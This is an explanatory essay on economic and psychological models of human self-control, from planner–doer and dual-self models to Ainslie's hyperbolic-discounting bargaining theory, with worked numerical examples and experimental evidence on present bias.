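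Shefrin and Thaler see the match between people and firms as strong support for their model. Much of this evidence would also fit Strotz's model, because a sophisticated person with no planner would join a Christmas club too. Rules that nobody enforces are better evidence for a planner, but they are the least complete part of the model. For example, nothing stops a student who turns down a loan in September from applying again in October. Shefrin and Thaler say that such a rule works only if it bypasses the doer's decision, and should therefore be simple and have few exceptions, but they don't explain how the bypass works.

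### Mental accounts

In the 1981 model, the doer is just as tempted to spend a dollar of savings as a dollar of wages. Shefrin (2020), in *Unfinished business*, recalls that the model lacked an account of temptation and of mental accounting, the practice of sorting money into categories and treating each differently. He and Thaler added both in 1988.

In the new version, people divide their wealth into current income, assets and future income. They spend most readily from the first and are most reluctant to touch the last. The planner now controls the doer by willpower, and the effort this takes depends on how much money is within reach. A simplified form of the equation that Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, uses for the doer's satisfaction is

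ln c − φ(m − c)²

where m is the most that the person could spend from the account and φ measures how hard they find it to hold back. Someone who spends 8 from an account of 10 holds back 2. If the account contains 12, they have to hold back 4 to spend the same amount, at four times the cost in willpower. Having 2 deducted from their pay before they see it would remove the extra cost. In standard theory, by contrast, it makes no difference which account the money is in.

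A person also incurs an entry fee, a fixed loss of satisfaction, when first drawing on an account. This helps enforce rules such as "don't dip into capital". Once people do draw on the account, they tend to take a sizeable amount rather than a little. Shefrin gives the example of a credit card. People may pay the full balance or leave a good part of it unpaid, but they don't set out to borrow a single dollar.

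Shefrin now attributes the enforcement of these rules to habit, which works automatically and requires little effort. This partly explains how a rule can bypass the doer, but not why habits hold for some people and not others. He allows that some people lack the discipline to keep income and assets apart, so the two merge into one large, tempting account. He has also begun to extend the model from total spending to spending on many different goods, partly because only a small minority of consumers say they set budgets and follow them.

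### Paying to change what one wants

In *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) specify how much utility a person loses by exercising self-control, which Shefrin and Thaler didn't specify exactly. They also offer a single explanation for several puzzles about how people treat time and risk.

In Fudenberg and Levine's dual-self model, a patient long-run self faces a new short-run self in each period. Both enjoy the same things in the present, but the short-run self doesn't care about the future. At the start of each period, the long-run self can change the short-run self's preferences, though doing so reduces the utility of both. The short-run self then does whatever it now likes best. In the simplest version, utility falls by a fixed amount, γ, for each unit of immediate pleasure that the person forgoes.

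Suppose a person can have something worth 10 now, or nothing now and a later gain that is worth 12 in today's terms. Waiting means forgoing 10 units of pleasure, which costs 10γ in self-control. The person resists only if

12 − 10γ > 10

and so only if γ is below 0.2.

If they had to choose a week earlier, neither option would affect the short-run self in charge at the time of the choice, so no restraint would be needed and the person would choose the 12 whatever their γ. Someone with a γ of 0.5 therefore plans to wait and then gives in. Their preference reverses even though the long-run self discounts exponentially throughout.

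In this model, commitment is also valuable because it spares the person from having to resist temptation. With a γ of 0.5, the person would take the 10, so they would pay up to 2 in advance to make it unavailable. With a γ of 0.1, they would resist, but resisting lowers their payoff by 1, so they would still pay up to 1 to avoid the temptation. In the games between successive selves, a person who was sure to wait would pay nothing for commitment. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer derive a similar cost of temptation in a model with only one self.

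*Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control* gives some support to the assumption that exerting self-control is unpleasant in itself. People who were keener to avoid mental effort also tended to have weaker self-control, as one would expect if self-control is a kind of effort that people dislike. But a correlation across individuals can have other causes.

The long-run self in effect makes every choice, because the short-run self follows whatever preferences it is given, but altering those preferences reduces utility. The game therefore becomes a single person's maximisation problem, which usually has one solution. Fudenberg and Levine see this as an advantage over games between successive selves, which can have many equilibria. They apply their model to the report due within four Saturdays. Writing it on the first Saturday means a utility loss of 3, plus 3γ for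 self-control. On the second, the loss is 5 plus 5γ, which is always more. On the last, it is 13, with nothing added for self-control because there is no longer a choice. The person therefore plans to write the report either at once or at the last moment, and never on the second Saturday, which is when O'Donoghue and Rabin's sophisticated person writes it.

Mental accounting also follows from the model. People decide how much to save while they are at the bank, where there is nothing to buy, and spend later at a nightclub. At the bank, they withdraw only as much cash as they want to spend, so they can spend it all without needing self-control. If they unexpectedly receive a small amount of cash at the nightclub, they spend all of that too. They save part of a large windfall because it is worth the effort of restraint.

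Fudenberg and Levine use their model to solve a puzzle posed by Matthew Rabin. Many people would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105. If someone with standard preferences would refuse this bet at any level of wealth below $350,000, then with $340,000 they should also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670, but hardly anyone would. In the model, a person at a nightclub has $300 in their pocket and $300,000 in total wealth. They refuse the small bet because they compare it with their pocket money, and accept the large one because they compare it with their total wealth. Fudenberg and Levine admit that quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives the same answer in this case, so the puzzle doesn't favour their model over Laibson's.

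A constant γ is probably too simple. Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin asked people to memorise a number and then choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. Of those remembering seven digits, 63 per cent chose the cake, compared with 41 per cent of those remembering two. When the experimenters showed photographs instead of the real desserts, the figures were 45 and 42 per cent. Fudenberg and Levine infer that memorising and self-control draw on the same limited resource. If so, restraint should also use up the resource, and each further unit of pleasure should be harder to give up than the last.

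If the cost of control rises more than proportionally with the pleasure forgone, a person's choice between two foods can depend on a third that they don't eat. Suppose broccoli gives no pleasure now and 12 units of benefit later, frozen yogurt gives 6 now and 5 later, and ice cream gives 10 now and nothing later. Suppose also that the cost of control is the square of the immediate pleasure forgone, divided by 40. If only broccoli and yogurt are available, broccoli is worth 12 − 0.9 = 11.1 and yogurt 11, so the person eats the broccoli. If ice cream is also available, broccoli falls to 12 − 2.5 = 9.5 and yogurt only to 11 − 0.4 = 10.6, so the person compromises on yogurt. If the cost per unit of forgone pleasure were a constant γ, adding ice cream would lower both values by the same amount and wouldn't change which of the two the person preferred.

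In the original model, a temptation has no pull if it lies even slightly beyond the current period, so the predictions depend heavily on whether a period lasts an hour or a day. Fudenberg and Levine (2012) found in *Timing and Self-Control* that their standard model was "excessively sensitive" to the timing of decisions, and that the problem disappears if the short-run self looks a little way ahead.

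### When the planner loses control

In Fudenberg and Levine's model, a person can always resist temptation if they are willing to make enough effort. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, assume that addicts sometimes can't. Their addict is usually in a "cold" mode and chooses sensibly. But a cue can trigger a "hot" mode, in which the addict takes the drug whether or not they would want to in the cold mode. Past use makes the addict more sensitive to cues. The addict understands this susceptibility and tries to manage it.

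A former smoker, for instance, might value an evening in a bar at 3 and put the harm of a relapse at 20. If the smell of smoke has a one in ten chance of triggering the hot mode, the expected loss is 2, so they go. If the chance is one in five, the expected loss is 4, so they stay at home. They have no control in the hot mode, so they can control themselves only by choosing where to be.

Bernheim and Rangel call choices made in the hot mode mistakes because they think a cue makes the brain represent the decision incompletely without changing the person's underlying preferences. They give this reason in an early draft, *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* (2002). In *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005), they describe drug use as sometimes a mistake and sometimes a rational choice.

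Fudenberg and Levine point out that someone who regrets a mistake may look much the same as someone who regrets giving in when self-control was unusually difficult. Calling a choice a mistake therefore depends on evidence about what happens in the brain, and on agreement about which brain processes count as malfunctions.

### Where the planner's aims come from

All of these models take the aims of the planner, the long-run self or the cold mode as given and treat them as the person's own. Shefrin and Thaler justify this by pointing to how people see their own conduct. A diner who always orders too much, for example, knows it and wishes they didn't. They argue that completing Strotz's theory requires only the assumption that the person shares Strotz's judgment that short-run impatience is excessive. Their planner cares only about the doers' satisfaction, so it isn't hostile to them.

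Fudenberg and Levine think the long-run self's utility "seems to be the obvious welfare criterion", meaning the standard for judging what is better for the person. Their two selves value the present in the same way and differ only because the short-run self ignores the future, so the long-run self's utility already includes everything the short-run self cares about. They accept that this argument fails if the two selves have different tastes in the present, or if the person is a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with no separate long-run self.

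The objection is that this builds the answer into the premises. A doer that cares about only one period can't have a reasonable view of how to balance that period against the rest of life, so it can never be right when it disagrees with the planner. Nor can the planner be wrong about that balance, because V defines the right balance. Someone who feels so guilty about spending that they never take a holiday may have a planner that gives too much weight to old age, but the model would count their frugality as successful self-control. Embrey notes that economists generally devise dual-self models to explain choices that look too impatient or impulsive by some "exogenously defined normative standard", meaning one set outside the model.

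Shefrin and Thaler had criticised Strotz for assuming that the earlier preference was right. Their own model makes a similar assumption within the person, by letting a planner judge which preference is right. This is plausible for the diner, who agrees with the planner's judgment. It is less plausible for Schelling's boy with too few blankets, who was warm when he planned the night and cold when he objected.

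## How can rival interests reach self-control without anyone in charge?

Shefrin and Thaler didn't fully explain why a student who turns down a subsidised loan in September doesn't apply for it in October. Ainslie explains this without a planner. A student who applies in October learns that they don't keep this kind of rule, and will find it harder to rely on the next one. That loss of confidence can outweigh the attraction of the loan.

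Ainslie has worked on this idea since the 1970s and calls it picoeconomics, or "micro-micro-economics". He tries to explain how willpower arises from hyperbolic discounting, without assuming a ruling self or a special supply of mental strength.

### A population of interests

Ainslie's basic concept is reward, meaning whatever makes a person more likely to repeat the behaviour that led to it. On his website, Picoeconomics, he describes an "interest" as the set of mental processes that someone has learned because they lead to a particular reward. A person who likes getting drunk has an interest in drinking, much as an economy has a coal interest, and may also have an interest in avoiding hangovers. An interest lasts only as long as it keeps leading to some reward.

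At any moment, a person does whatever promises the most reward after discounting for delay. With hyperbolic discounting, drinking may look best at eight in the evening and staying sober at every other time of day. The interest in sobriety will therefore fail unless it includes some way of getting through the evening. The person can precommit, keep their attention off drink, or stop the appetite before it builds up.

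No interest is permanently the planner. *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012) gives the example of an ill-advised practical joke. Someone who cares about their friendships has to restrain the wish to play it. But if they go ahead, they have to restrain the urge to rush it or to panic halfway through. The interest in the joke acts like a doer in the first conflict and a planner in the second. This is hard to fit into any model that gives the two roles to separate parts of the mind with different abilities.

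When Ainslie says that these interests bargain, he means that a person's predictions of their own later choices affect what they choose now. The interests are not separate people inside the mind who talk to each other.

### Choosing for several weeks at once

The hyperbolic chooser with a k of 0.5 per day prefers 50 today to 100 in three days. Suppose the same choice recurs every week, and the person can decide today for several weeks at once. Ainslie calls this bundling. Each series is worth the sum of the discounted values of its rewards.

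| Number of weekly choices | Always taking the 50 | Always waiting for the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 61.1 | 56.7 |
| 3 | 67.4 | 67.2 |
| 4 | 71.7 | 74.9 |
| 5 | 75.0 | 80.9 |
| 6 | 77.7 | 85.9 |

The person prefers the smaller-sooner series for one to three choices and the larger-later series for four or more. By waiting today, the person loses 10 in value. But the later choices are all far enough away that the person prefers the 100, by 5.6 in the second week, 4.3 in the third and 3.3 in the fourth. By the fourth week, these gains add up to more than 10.

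Bundling doesn't change an exponential discounter's choice. With a δ of 0.7, the 100 is worth 0.686 times as much as the 50 in every pair, so the totals have the same ratio over any number of weeks. Over six weeks, the totals are 37.4 for waiting and 54.5 for giving in.

Ainslie goes further and argues that quasi-hyperbolic discounting can't properly explain bundling either, but that depends on δ. With β at 0.4 and δ at 1, a person who decides for just two weeks values waiting at 40 + 40 = 80 and giving in at 50 + 20 = 70, so bundling works very well. Ainslie answers that a δ so close to 1 already assumes most of the patience that a theory of self-control should explain, since infants and animals discount steeply. In his example, rewards of 10 arrive at intervals of ten time units, and the first is worth 1 today. At a constant discount rate, four of them are worth 1.11 together, and no number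 of them would reach 1.12. With hyperbolic discounting, four are worth 2.15 and ten are worth 3.08. This is a reasonable argument about how people become patient, but it doesn't show that a fairly patient adult with a weakness for immediate rewards couldn't bundle.

Experiments with students and rats have found extra patience when rewards come in bundles, although the effect in people was not dramatic.

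### Why not start next week?

People usually can't settle their choices for the next six weeks today, because they will be free to choose again each time. Giving in today and resisting from then on is also worth more over six weeks (50 + 45.9 = 95.9) than resisting throughout (85.9). But the same plan will look just as good next week, and someone who makes this plan afresh each week will give in every time, which is worth only 77.7 from today's point of view.

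Bundling therefore needs something to enforce it. Ainslie proposes that people treat the present choice as a test case. How they respond to today's temptation is their best evidence of how they will respond to next week's. If they give in today, they can expect to keep giving in.

This puts the present self and the expected later selves in something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The outcome is worth 95.9 to the present self if it gives in and the later ones resist, 85.9 if all of them resist, 77.7 if all give in, and 67.7 if it resists and every later self gives in. In an ordinary repeated game, a player who cheats can expect the others to retaliate. A later self can't retaliate against an earlier one, but Ainslie thinks that loss of confidence has the same effect. A recovering alcoholic who takes one drink has less reason to refuse the next, because they no longer expect to stay sober.

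The example also shows how strong this effect has to be. Let p be the chance that the person sees of resisting in each later week if they resist today, and q the chance if they give in today. For the five later weeks, always resisting is worth 45.9 and always giving in is worth 27.7, a difference of 18.2. The person should resist today only if

40 + 27.7 + 18.2p > 50 + 27.7 + 18.2q

which means that p must exceed q by more than 10/18.2, or about 0.55. Giving in once must therefore cut the perceived chance of later resistance by more than about 55 percentage points. This is a lot for one lapse. If the person looks ahead over ten choices, the figure falls to about 40 points, because more is at stake.

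Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, make the same point with a thought experiment. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that they will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever they do today. The smoker then has no reason to refuse a cigarette now. If the angel says instead that they will never smoke again after today, the cigarette is harmless, so they again have no reason to refuse it. In both cases p equals q. Refusing is worthwhile only if today's choice might affect whether the smoker smokes in the future.

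The series also has to be open-ended, like the fruit tree's harvests. If there were exactly six choices, only three would be left by the fourth week, and the table shows that giving in is then better even for someone who could bind themselves to resist all three times. The earlier selves would therefore have less to protect by resisting.

### Rules, bright lines and excuses

A personal rule, such as "no cigarettes" or "no drinking before nine", specifies which choices count as test cases. The person keeps the rule because breaking it once would damage their confidence that they will keep it later. Ainslie compares this to the way countries have avoided using nuclear weapons. No world government enforces the restraint, but each country can see that a single use might end it.

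People can exploit a rule like this by making exceptions. If today really is different, a person can give in without learning anything about how they will behave next week, and still collect the whole 95.9. An alcoholic might reason that a drink on New Year's Eve won't affect the rest of the year. Ainslie points out that the same reasoning could cover their birthday, then a friend's birthday, then Saturdays. A good excuse comes up rarely and is hard to arrange. Someone who runs every morning can skip a day because of a storm and lose nothing, but skipping because they don't feel like it puts the habit at risk.

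The rule works better if it has a bright line, a boundary that stands out from any other the person might propose. A rule against smoking has one, between some smoking and none, but a rule to eat moderately doesn't, because no clear boundary separates a moderate dinner from a slightly less moderate one. Ainslie uses this to explain why most smokers eventually quit for good and about half of alcoholics recover, while only about 5 per cent of overweight dieters keep the weight off. The pattern fits, but dieters are also at a disadvantage because they can't give up food altogether and they get hungrier as they lose weight.

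Alcoholics Anonymous tells its members to admit that they are helpless against alcohol. On Ainslie's account, this admission strengthens their will by ruling out exceptions. People who believe that any drink will lead to complete loss of control can't tell themselves that this one doesn't count.

### What rules cost

A person who keeps a rule for fear of breaking it may start to care more about precedents than about the choice itself. For example, they may wonder whether a sandwich violated their diet rather than whether they were hungry. Since they can't be sure how they will later judge today's choice, they may refuse many harmless things. Ainslie and Monterosso think this causes compulsive behaviour.

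Rules also make lapses more damaging. Suppose someone has been 90 per cent confident of refusing cigarettes each week, but is only 30 per cent confident after one lapse. If another lapse would lower this to 20 per cent, only 10 points are at stake, far fewer than the 55 needed to make resisting worthwhile. Psychologists have observed collapses of this kind in drinkers, dieters and smokers, and call them the abstinence violation effect. In a 1977 experiment, Stephen Maisto and colleagues found that alcoholics felt craving when they believed they had drunk alcohol, whether or not their drink contained any. This supports the idea that people's beliefs about their own conduct can matter as much as the drug.

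People may give up on a rule in one area so that they can keep it in others. Ainslie (2021), in *Willpower with and without effort*, describes a student who means to speak up in class but loses their nerve. If they see this as a sign that they will fail in other situations too, they have a reason not to try again. Deciding "I can't talk in class" confines the failure to class, but they then no longer expect to succeed there, and so they fail. Ainslie calls such areas "lapse districts" and thinks some phobias and addictions begin this way.

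People also have a motive not to notice their own lapses. Ainslie and Monterosso compare them to a country that has threatened war in certain circumstances, which then arise. The country can avoid both war and a loss of credibility if it can seem not to have noticed. Similarly, people may fail to notice where their money goes while believing they are keeping to a budget, or gain weight while believing they hardly eat.

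Finally, people can more easily make rules about things they can count. A fixed daily limit on calories is easier to enforce than a rule to stop eating when full, even if the second rule would lead to a better life. Someone whose rule is to save as much money as possible can become a miser. When rules shut out too much pleasure, an occasional binge may serve the person's long-range interest. For Ainslie and Monterosso, having a strong will is therefore very different from being rational. Unlike the planner–doer model, Ainslie's allows for too much self-control, since a person can keep a rule faithfully and get less reward over the long run than they would have without it.

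### Resolve and suppression

Until recently, Ainslie used "willpower" only for this kind of bargaining. In his 2021 article he calls it resolve and distinguishes it from suppression, keeping one's attention off a temptation or reducing one's appetite for it. He compares the two to ways legislators can pass an unpopular measure. Resolve is like attaching the measure to a larger and more popular bill, while suppression is like refusing to let opponents speak while one's own side controls the floor.

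Suppression works by keeping a person from weighing the alternatives again. Everyone uses it for small things, such as not reconsidering halfway through a jump over a puddle, and it can also get someone past a plate of chocolates. But sooner or later the person will reconsider. Resolve can survive this because the person has a reason to resist even while considering the temptation. Ainslie thinks self-control over months or years depends on resolve, with suppression helping in difficult moments.

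He also thinks that only suppression inherently takes effort, because it uses attention that the person could give to something more enjoyable. Resolve takes effort mainly when there is a plausible excuse to argue about, and can be easy when there is none. Reuven Dar and colleagues found that Orthodox Jews who smoked on other days had no urge to smoke on the Sabbath, and that flight attendants had none during flights. In the simplest version of Fudenberg and Levine's model, however, resisting a given pleasure always takes the same effort. The flight attendants are weak evidence against that model because they weren't allowed to smoke, and the model also predicts that people don't need self-control when a temptation isn't available. The Orthodox smokers are better evidence because they could have lit a cigarette but kept the rule themselves, though they also had a religious community around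 them.

Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, accept the distinction but think the easy cases are habits left over from earlier resolve, not resolve itself. Ainslie replied that this point of usage "could be argued either way". Michael Inzlicht and Malte Friese's commentary, *Willpower is overrated*, raises much the same question. They note that people's success rate at resisting temptation in daily life varies greatly between studies and was below half in one. They also say that people who are best at meeting their goals rely on routines and good habits instead. According to Ainslie, those habits are what successful resolve looks like.

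He offers a test for whether a habit depends on resolve. Without one, he could credit every success to resolve, and the claim would be empty. A few departures from a mere routine, such as putting on one's clothes in a certain order, don't matter. But a habit that depends on resolve should weaken after a few lapses without an excuse, even if the person has kept it up for years. People should also feel a small rush of pleasure when something outside their control excuses them from such a habit for a day.

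### Learning about oneself from what one did

Ainslie's bargain works only if people learn something about themselves from a lapse. In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, the economists Bénabou and Tirole (2004) explain why they might. They assume that people don't know exactly how strong their will is and can't accurately remember how a past temptation felt. But people can remember what they did, and they use it to judge their willpower, a judgment Bénabou and Tirole call self-reputation. A person may resist today to keep a good opinion of their willpower, because tomorrow they will attempt something difficult only if they think they can carry it through.

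Suppose, as a simplification, that strong-willed people always resist temptation, while weak-willed people resist one time in four, when the temptation is mild. Someone who thinks there is a one in five chance that they are strong-willed should raise this to one in two if they resist, since 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5. Their chance of resisting next time is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 62.5 per cent. If they give in, they know they are weak-willed, and the chance is 25 per cent. The difference of 37.5 percentage points isn't enough to make them resist in the six-week example, which required about 55.

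Suppose they resist once, perhaps on an easy day, and so begin the next week with a confidence of one in two. The same calculation gives an 85 per cent chance of later resistance if they hold out again, compared with 25 per cent if they don't. The difference is now 60 percentage points, which gives them enough reason to resist. Bénabou and Tirole also find that self-control increases with self-confidence. Their model is more complicated because weak-willed people also have a reason to protect their reputation, and the more often they resist for that reason, the weaker resisting is as evidence of a strong will.

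Outside constraints can weaken self-control in this model. If a friend had locked up the cigarettes during the first week, the person wouldn't have smoked, but they would have learned nothing about their will. They would begin the second week with the same one in five chance and only 37.5 points at stake, so they would give in once the friend returned the key. For Strotz's planner, a free and reliable commitment device has no drawback. In this model, it keeps people from learning whether they can resist, though it may still be worth using when a single lapse would be disastrous.

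Bénabou and Tirole also identify some of the harms that Ainslie described. People who worry about what a single indulgence would reveal about them may adopt rules that are much too rigid and become misers, workaholics or anorexics.

Ainslie welcomes most of this but thinks Bénabou and Tirole reach it by a "roundabout route". They start from quasi-hyperbolic discounting and need imperfect memory to make a person's own actions informative, whereas he starts from true hyperbolic curves. The difference seems smaller than he suggests, because his theory also requires people to be uncertain about what they will do, and bad memory for past feelings could plausibly explain that uncertainty. A person who knew their own k precisely and remembered every temptation perfectly would learn little from one more cigarette.

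### A sign or a cause?

The philosopher Michael Bratman objected in 1999 that Ainslie had confused evidence with reasons. A lapse may be a sign that a person will lapse again without causing them to. If it is only a sign, refusing a cigarette to get better evidence about one's future does not make that future any better. In a review of Ainslie's 2001 book *Breakdown of Will*, Scott-Kakures thought that the objection still applied. Someone who reasons that they abstained yesterday and so will abstain today seems to be predicting their behaviour instead of deciding what to do.

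Bratman and others also denied that the selves are in a true prisoner's dilemma, because no self ever has a motive to punish an earlier one. Ainslie agrees that selves lack this motive but says it makes no practical difference, because a self that sees a past lapse has less reason to expect later selves to cooperate, and so less reason to cooperate itself.

To show that the logic works without punishment, Ainslie describes a game he played with a roomful of people. Each in turn could either take a dollar or have ten cents added to everybody's total, including their own. A player who turns down the dollar loses 90 cents, and no one who has already played can respond. Cooperating therefore pays only if it leads more than nine later players to cooperate who otherwise wouldn't have. Ainslie says that it pays if and only if the player expects later players to cooperate, which isn't quite right,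 because a player who was sure that they would cooperate regardless should take the dollar. Likewise, in the example of the smoker's angel, confidence about the future gives the smoker a reason to resist only if it depends on what the smoker does now.

Ainslie therefore needs a lapse to be a cause as well as a sign, and it can be both. Tomorrow's self remembers today's cigarette, becomes less confident of quitting, and so has less reason to refuse another. The lapse affects tomorrow's choice by changing a belief, much as news of a bank's losses can cause a run. Bratman's thermometer problem arises only if tomorrow's self will ignore or forget today's choice, or already knows how strong its will is. In those cases, today's choice would be only a symptom, and Ainslie could not explain restraint.

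This reply explains how fear of a precedent can influence people, but it doesn't show that they are right to be influenced by it. Tomorrow's self loses confidence because it treats the lapse as informative, and it might do better to disregard the lapse and try again. Someone who has just had a cigarette would be better off if they could see it as a single mistake. Bratman himself thinks a plan can give a person a reason to stick to it that doesn't come from predicting their behaviour.

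Ainslie's theory drew many other responses in the commentaries that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with Ainslie (2005), *Précis of Breakdown of Will*. One of these, *The will* (2005), accepts that commitments get some of their force from what present action predicts, but denies that this involves bargaining between interests or momentary selves. The calculation with p and q supports that criticism, because it contains one person's expectations and no second party. The language of bargaining isn't essential to the theory, but it is still useful for describing excuses, which work rather like proposals to renegotiate a deal.

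In *Shaping your past selves*, Jeanne Peijnenburg argues that an action can shape what one did before, as well as set a precedent. On one reading, a smoker who refuses today's cigarette makes yesterday's an isolated slip rather than the start of a relapse. This would give people a reason to resist just after a lapse, when Ainslie's theory gives them the least reason to.

Several commentators on the 2021 article asked where resolve comes from and what it depends on. Metcalfe and Jacobs, in *Stress and imagining future selves*, argued that resolve requires access to one's future selves, and that a person in a "hot" emotional state can lose that access. Ainslie answered that marathon runners and firefighters, whom they mention, rely on resolve precisely when they are exhausted or in danger. Stephen Setman and Daniel Kelly suggested that people first learned to make promises in public, where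 breaking one would damage their reputation, and then used the same technique on themselves. Ainslie found this plausible but thought that a person could also bargain with themselves in isolation, as Robinson Crusoe did when he rationed his seed grain, although Crusoe had grown up among other people.

The philosopher and economist Don Ross questioned whether a population of interests could manage without anyone in charge. He pointed out that real markets are usually volatile and inefficient unless someone regulates them well, and concluded that resolve "requires good government". Ainslie and Monterosso had given a partial answer in 2003. In their account, people develop something like an executive, which decides what counts as a test case and how far a precedent extends. This executive consists of learned habits of judgment, which survive because they bring more reward over the long run,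 just as elected leaders stay in office by satisfying the groups that support them. This explains how government could arise among the interests without an initial ruler, but it doesn't guarantee that the government will be good, as the miser and the anorexic show.

The theory's flexibility makes it hard to test. *Problems with internalization* (2005) argues that Ainslie takes concepts that get their meaning from visible behaviour and its consequences, and moves them inside the head. A dieter who eats the cake may have found an excuse, lost confidence in the rule or never thought of the cake as a test case, and an observer can't easily tell which. Ainslie accepts that nobody could predict a person's choices with certainty even from full knowledge of their incentives, because the choices also depend on how the person interprets them. In 2012 he thought the best evidence for his theory might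 be that it needed fewer assumptions than its rivals. The theory does make some testable predictions, such as that telling people their present choice is a good guide to their later ones will make them more patient.

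## Do people choose as the models predict?

All of these models predict that some people will switch to a smaller reward as it comes closer, and that some will try to stop themselves. The models disagree mainly about whether people can stop themselves only in advance, as Strotz's successive selves do, or also at the moment of temptation, as a planner or Ainslie's interests can. Experimenters have studied the switch much more than the attempts to prevent it.

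### Rewards that come closer

Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, gave six hungry pigeons 40 to 45 choices a day. Pecking a green key gave a bird two seconds' access to food after a delay that the experimenters varied, while pecking a white key gave it more food after a longer delay. The birds tended to choose the smaller meal when it was available soon and the larger one when both were further off.

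In an earlier experiment, *Impulse control in pigeons* (1974), Ainslie gave ten pigeons a way to remove a temptation. A bird that pecked a key when it lit up got a little food at once, while a bird that held back got more food soon afterwards. Most of the birds took the immediate food on more than 95 per cent of trials. But they could keep the tempting option from appearing by pecking a differently coloured key slightly earlier, and three birds learned to do this consistently. Those three didn't make the early peck when it had no effect on the later choice.

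Pigeons presumably don't plan their whole lives, so neither preference reversal nor precommitment seems to require a planner like Shefrin and Thaler's. The three birds may not have foreseen their own weakness either. They could have learned that the early peck led to more food, and pecked while both meals were still far enough away for the larger one to look better.

People reverse their preferences too. Kirby and Herrnstein (1995), in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, offered people pairs of delayed rewards and varied the delays. Of 36 people, 34 switched from the larger-later reward to the smaller-sooner one as both delays became shorter. Whether people reverse their preferences depends on the reward and the timescale. Ainslie notes that they didn't when experimenters paid out small sums of money during a single session. They regularly do when the reward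 is relief from a loud noise, or money delayed by weeks, months or years.

Most of these experiments vary the reward's delay from one question to the next, but don't test whether a person later changes their mind about the same reward. Yoram Halevy tested this in *Time Consistency* (2015). At least half of his participants stuck to their earlier choices. Among those who didn't, about half had shown no sign of a declining discount rate in their answers to questions about different delays. Their circumstances may have changed, or they may have chosen carelessly. A change of mind over time is therefore weaker evidence for Strotz's model than it first appears.

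### Work and money

Most experiments use money, although the theory is about when people experience pleasure rather than when they are paid. Participants may also choose the earlier payment because they doubt the experimenter will deliver the later one. Several studies that made all payments equally reliable and easy to collect found almost no present bias on average.

In *Working Over Time* (2013, published in final form in 2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger asked people to schedule unpleasant work. They recruited 102 participants at Berkeley for seven weeks and paid $100 at the end to everyone who completed the work, so that participants' choices affected only when they worked. One job was to transcribe blurry, meaningless Greek letters, and the other was to complete rows in Tetris. Each task took a little under a minute.

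In the first week, participants divided up to 50 tasks of each kind between the second and third weeks, at five exchange rates. At one rate, each task done in the earlier week replaced half a task in the later one, and at another it replaced one and a half. They divided the tasks again in the second week, on the day the earlier work was due. A random draw then decided which of their choices they had to carry out. Everyone did ten tasks of each kind before choosing, so they knew what the work was like.

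The 80 participants in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the earlier week when choosing in advance, but 24.1 when that week arrived, a drop of about 9 per cent. This corresponds to a β of 0.89. They also divided $20 between dates three or six weeks apart, with immediate payments made in cash. For money, β was 0.97, or 0.99 for the three-week delays alone.

Individuals vary a lot around these averages. Augenblick and colleagues classified 56 per cent of participants as present-biased about work, but 29 per cent chose to do more work when the day came than they had planned, which none of the models explains. Some of this variation is probably error, but error is a less plausible explanation for why more people put work off than brought it forward. Participants who put work off in the first three weeks were also more likely to do so in the next three.

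The study may understate present bias. Each choice made on the day had only a 9 per cent chance of counting, so the immediate benefit of putting work off was far from certain. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks and compared the choices they made two days ahead with those they made when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect. This is a problem for much of the literature, because experimenters often carry out only one of many choices, picked at random.

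*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) pooled 220 estimates from 28 articles that all asked people to divide a budget between dates. People were present-biased on average, but results varied widely between studies, mostly because of the difference between money and other rewards. Researchers also seemed somewhat more likely to report estimates that showed present bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* covers 86 studies and corrects for this selective reporting.

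| Evidence | Reward | β |
|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and colleagues | Money | 0.97 |
| Augenblick and colleagues | Work | 0.89 |
| *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* | Money | 0.94 (0.91 to 0.97) |
| *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* | Anything except money | 0.75 (0.64 to 0.86) |

The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals. In the meta-analysis, present bias is stronger for work than for money, but weaker than for non-monetary rewards, such as things people consume.

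These estimates imply less present bias than the values theorists often use in their examples. If δ is 1, a person gives up a larger later reward for a smaller immediate one only if the smaller is worth more than β times the larger. With a β of 0.75, someone would take 80 now over 100 later, but not 50 now. Laibson's illustrative β of 0.6 is just below the range for non-monetary rewards. A β of 0.89 is slightly too high to produce O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, in which someone puts off seven hours of work and does eight hours later.

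Present bias can be strong for money too. Cheung, Tymula and Wang followed 697 low-income Chinese high-school students and found strong present bias for both money and food. The two biases were moderately correlated, and the students' time preferences predicted their drinking and school performance. Teenagers with little money may not be able to save or borrow easily, which would make receiving money today more like consuming something today.

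These results are evidence against exponential discounting as a complete account of how people choose, but they don't favour any one of the rival models. Putting off the Greek letters could mean that a new self had taken charge, that restraint took too much effort for the planner, or that an interest in leisure temporarily won.

### Why half of adults' choices look consistent

Ericson and Laibson write that researchers now ask which model best explains departures from the exponential model, rather than whether the exponential model is accurate. In *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie observes that apparently none of the 26 commentators on his theory of willpower disputed hyperbolic discounting. Yet exponential discounting predicts choices about money rather well.

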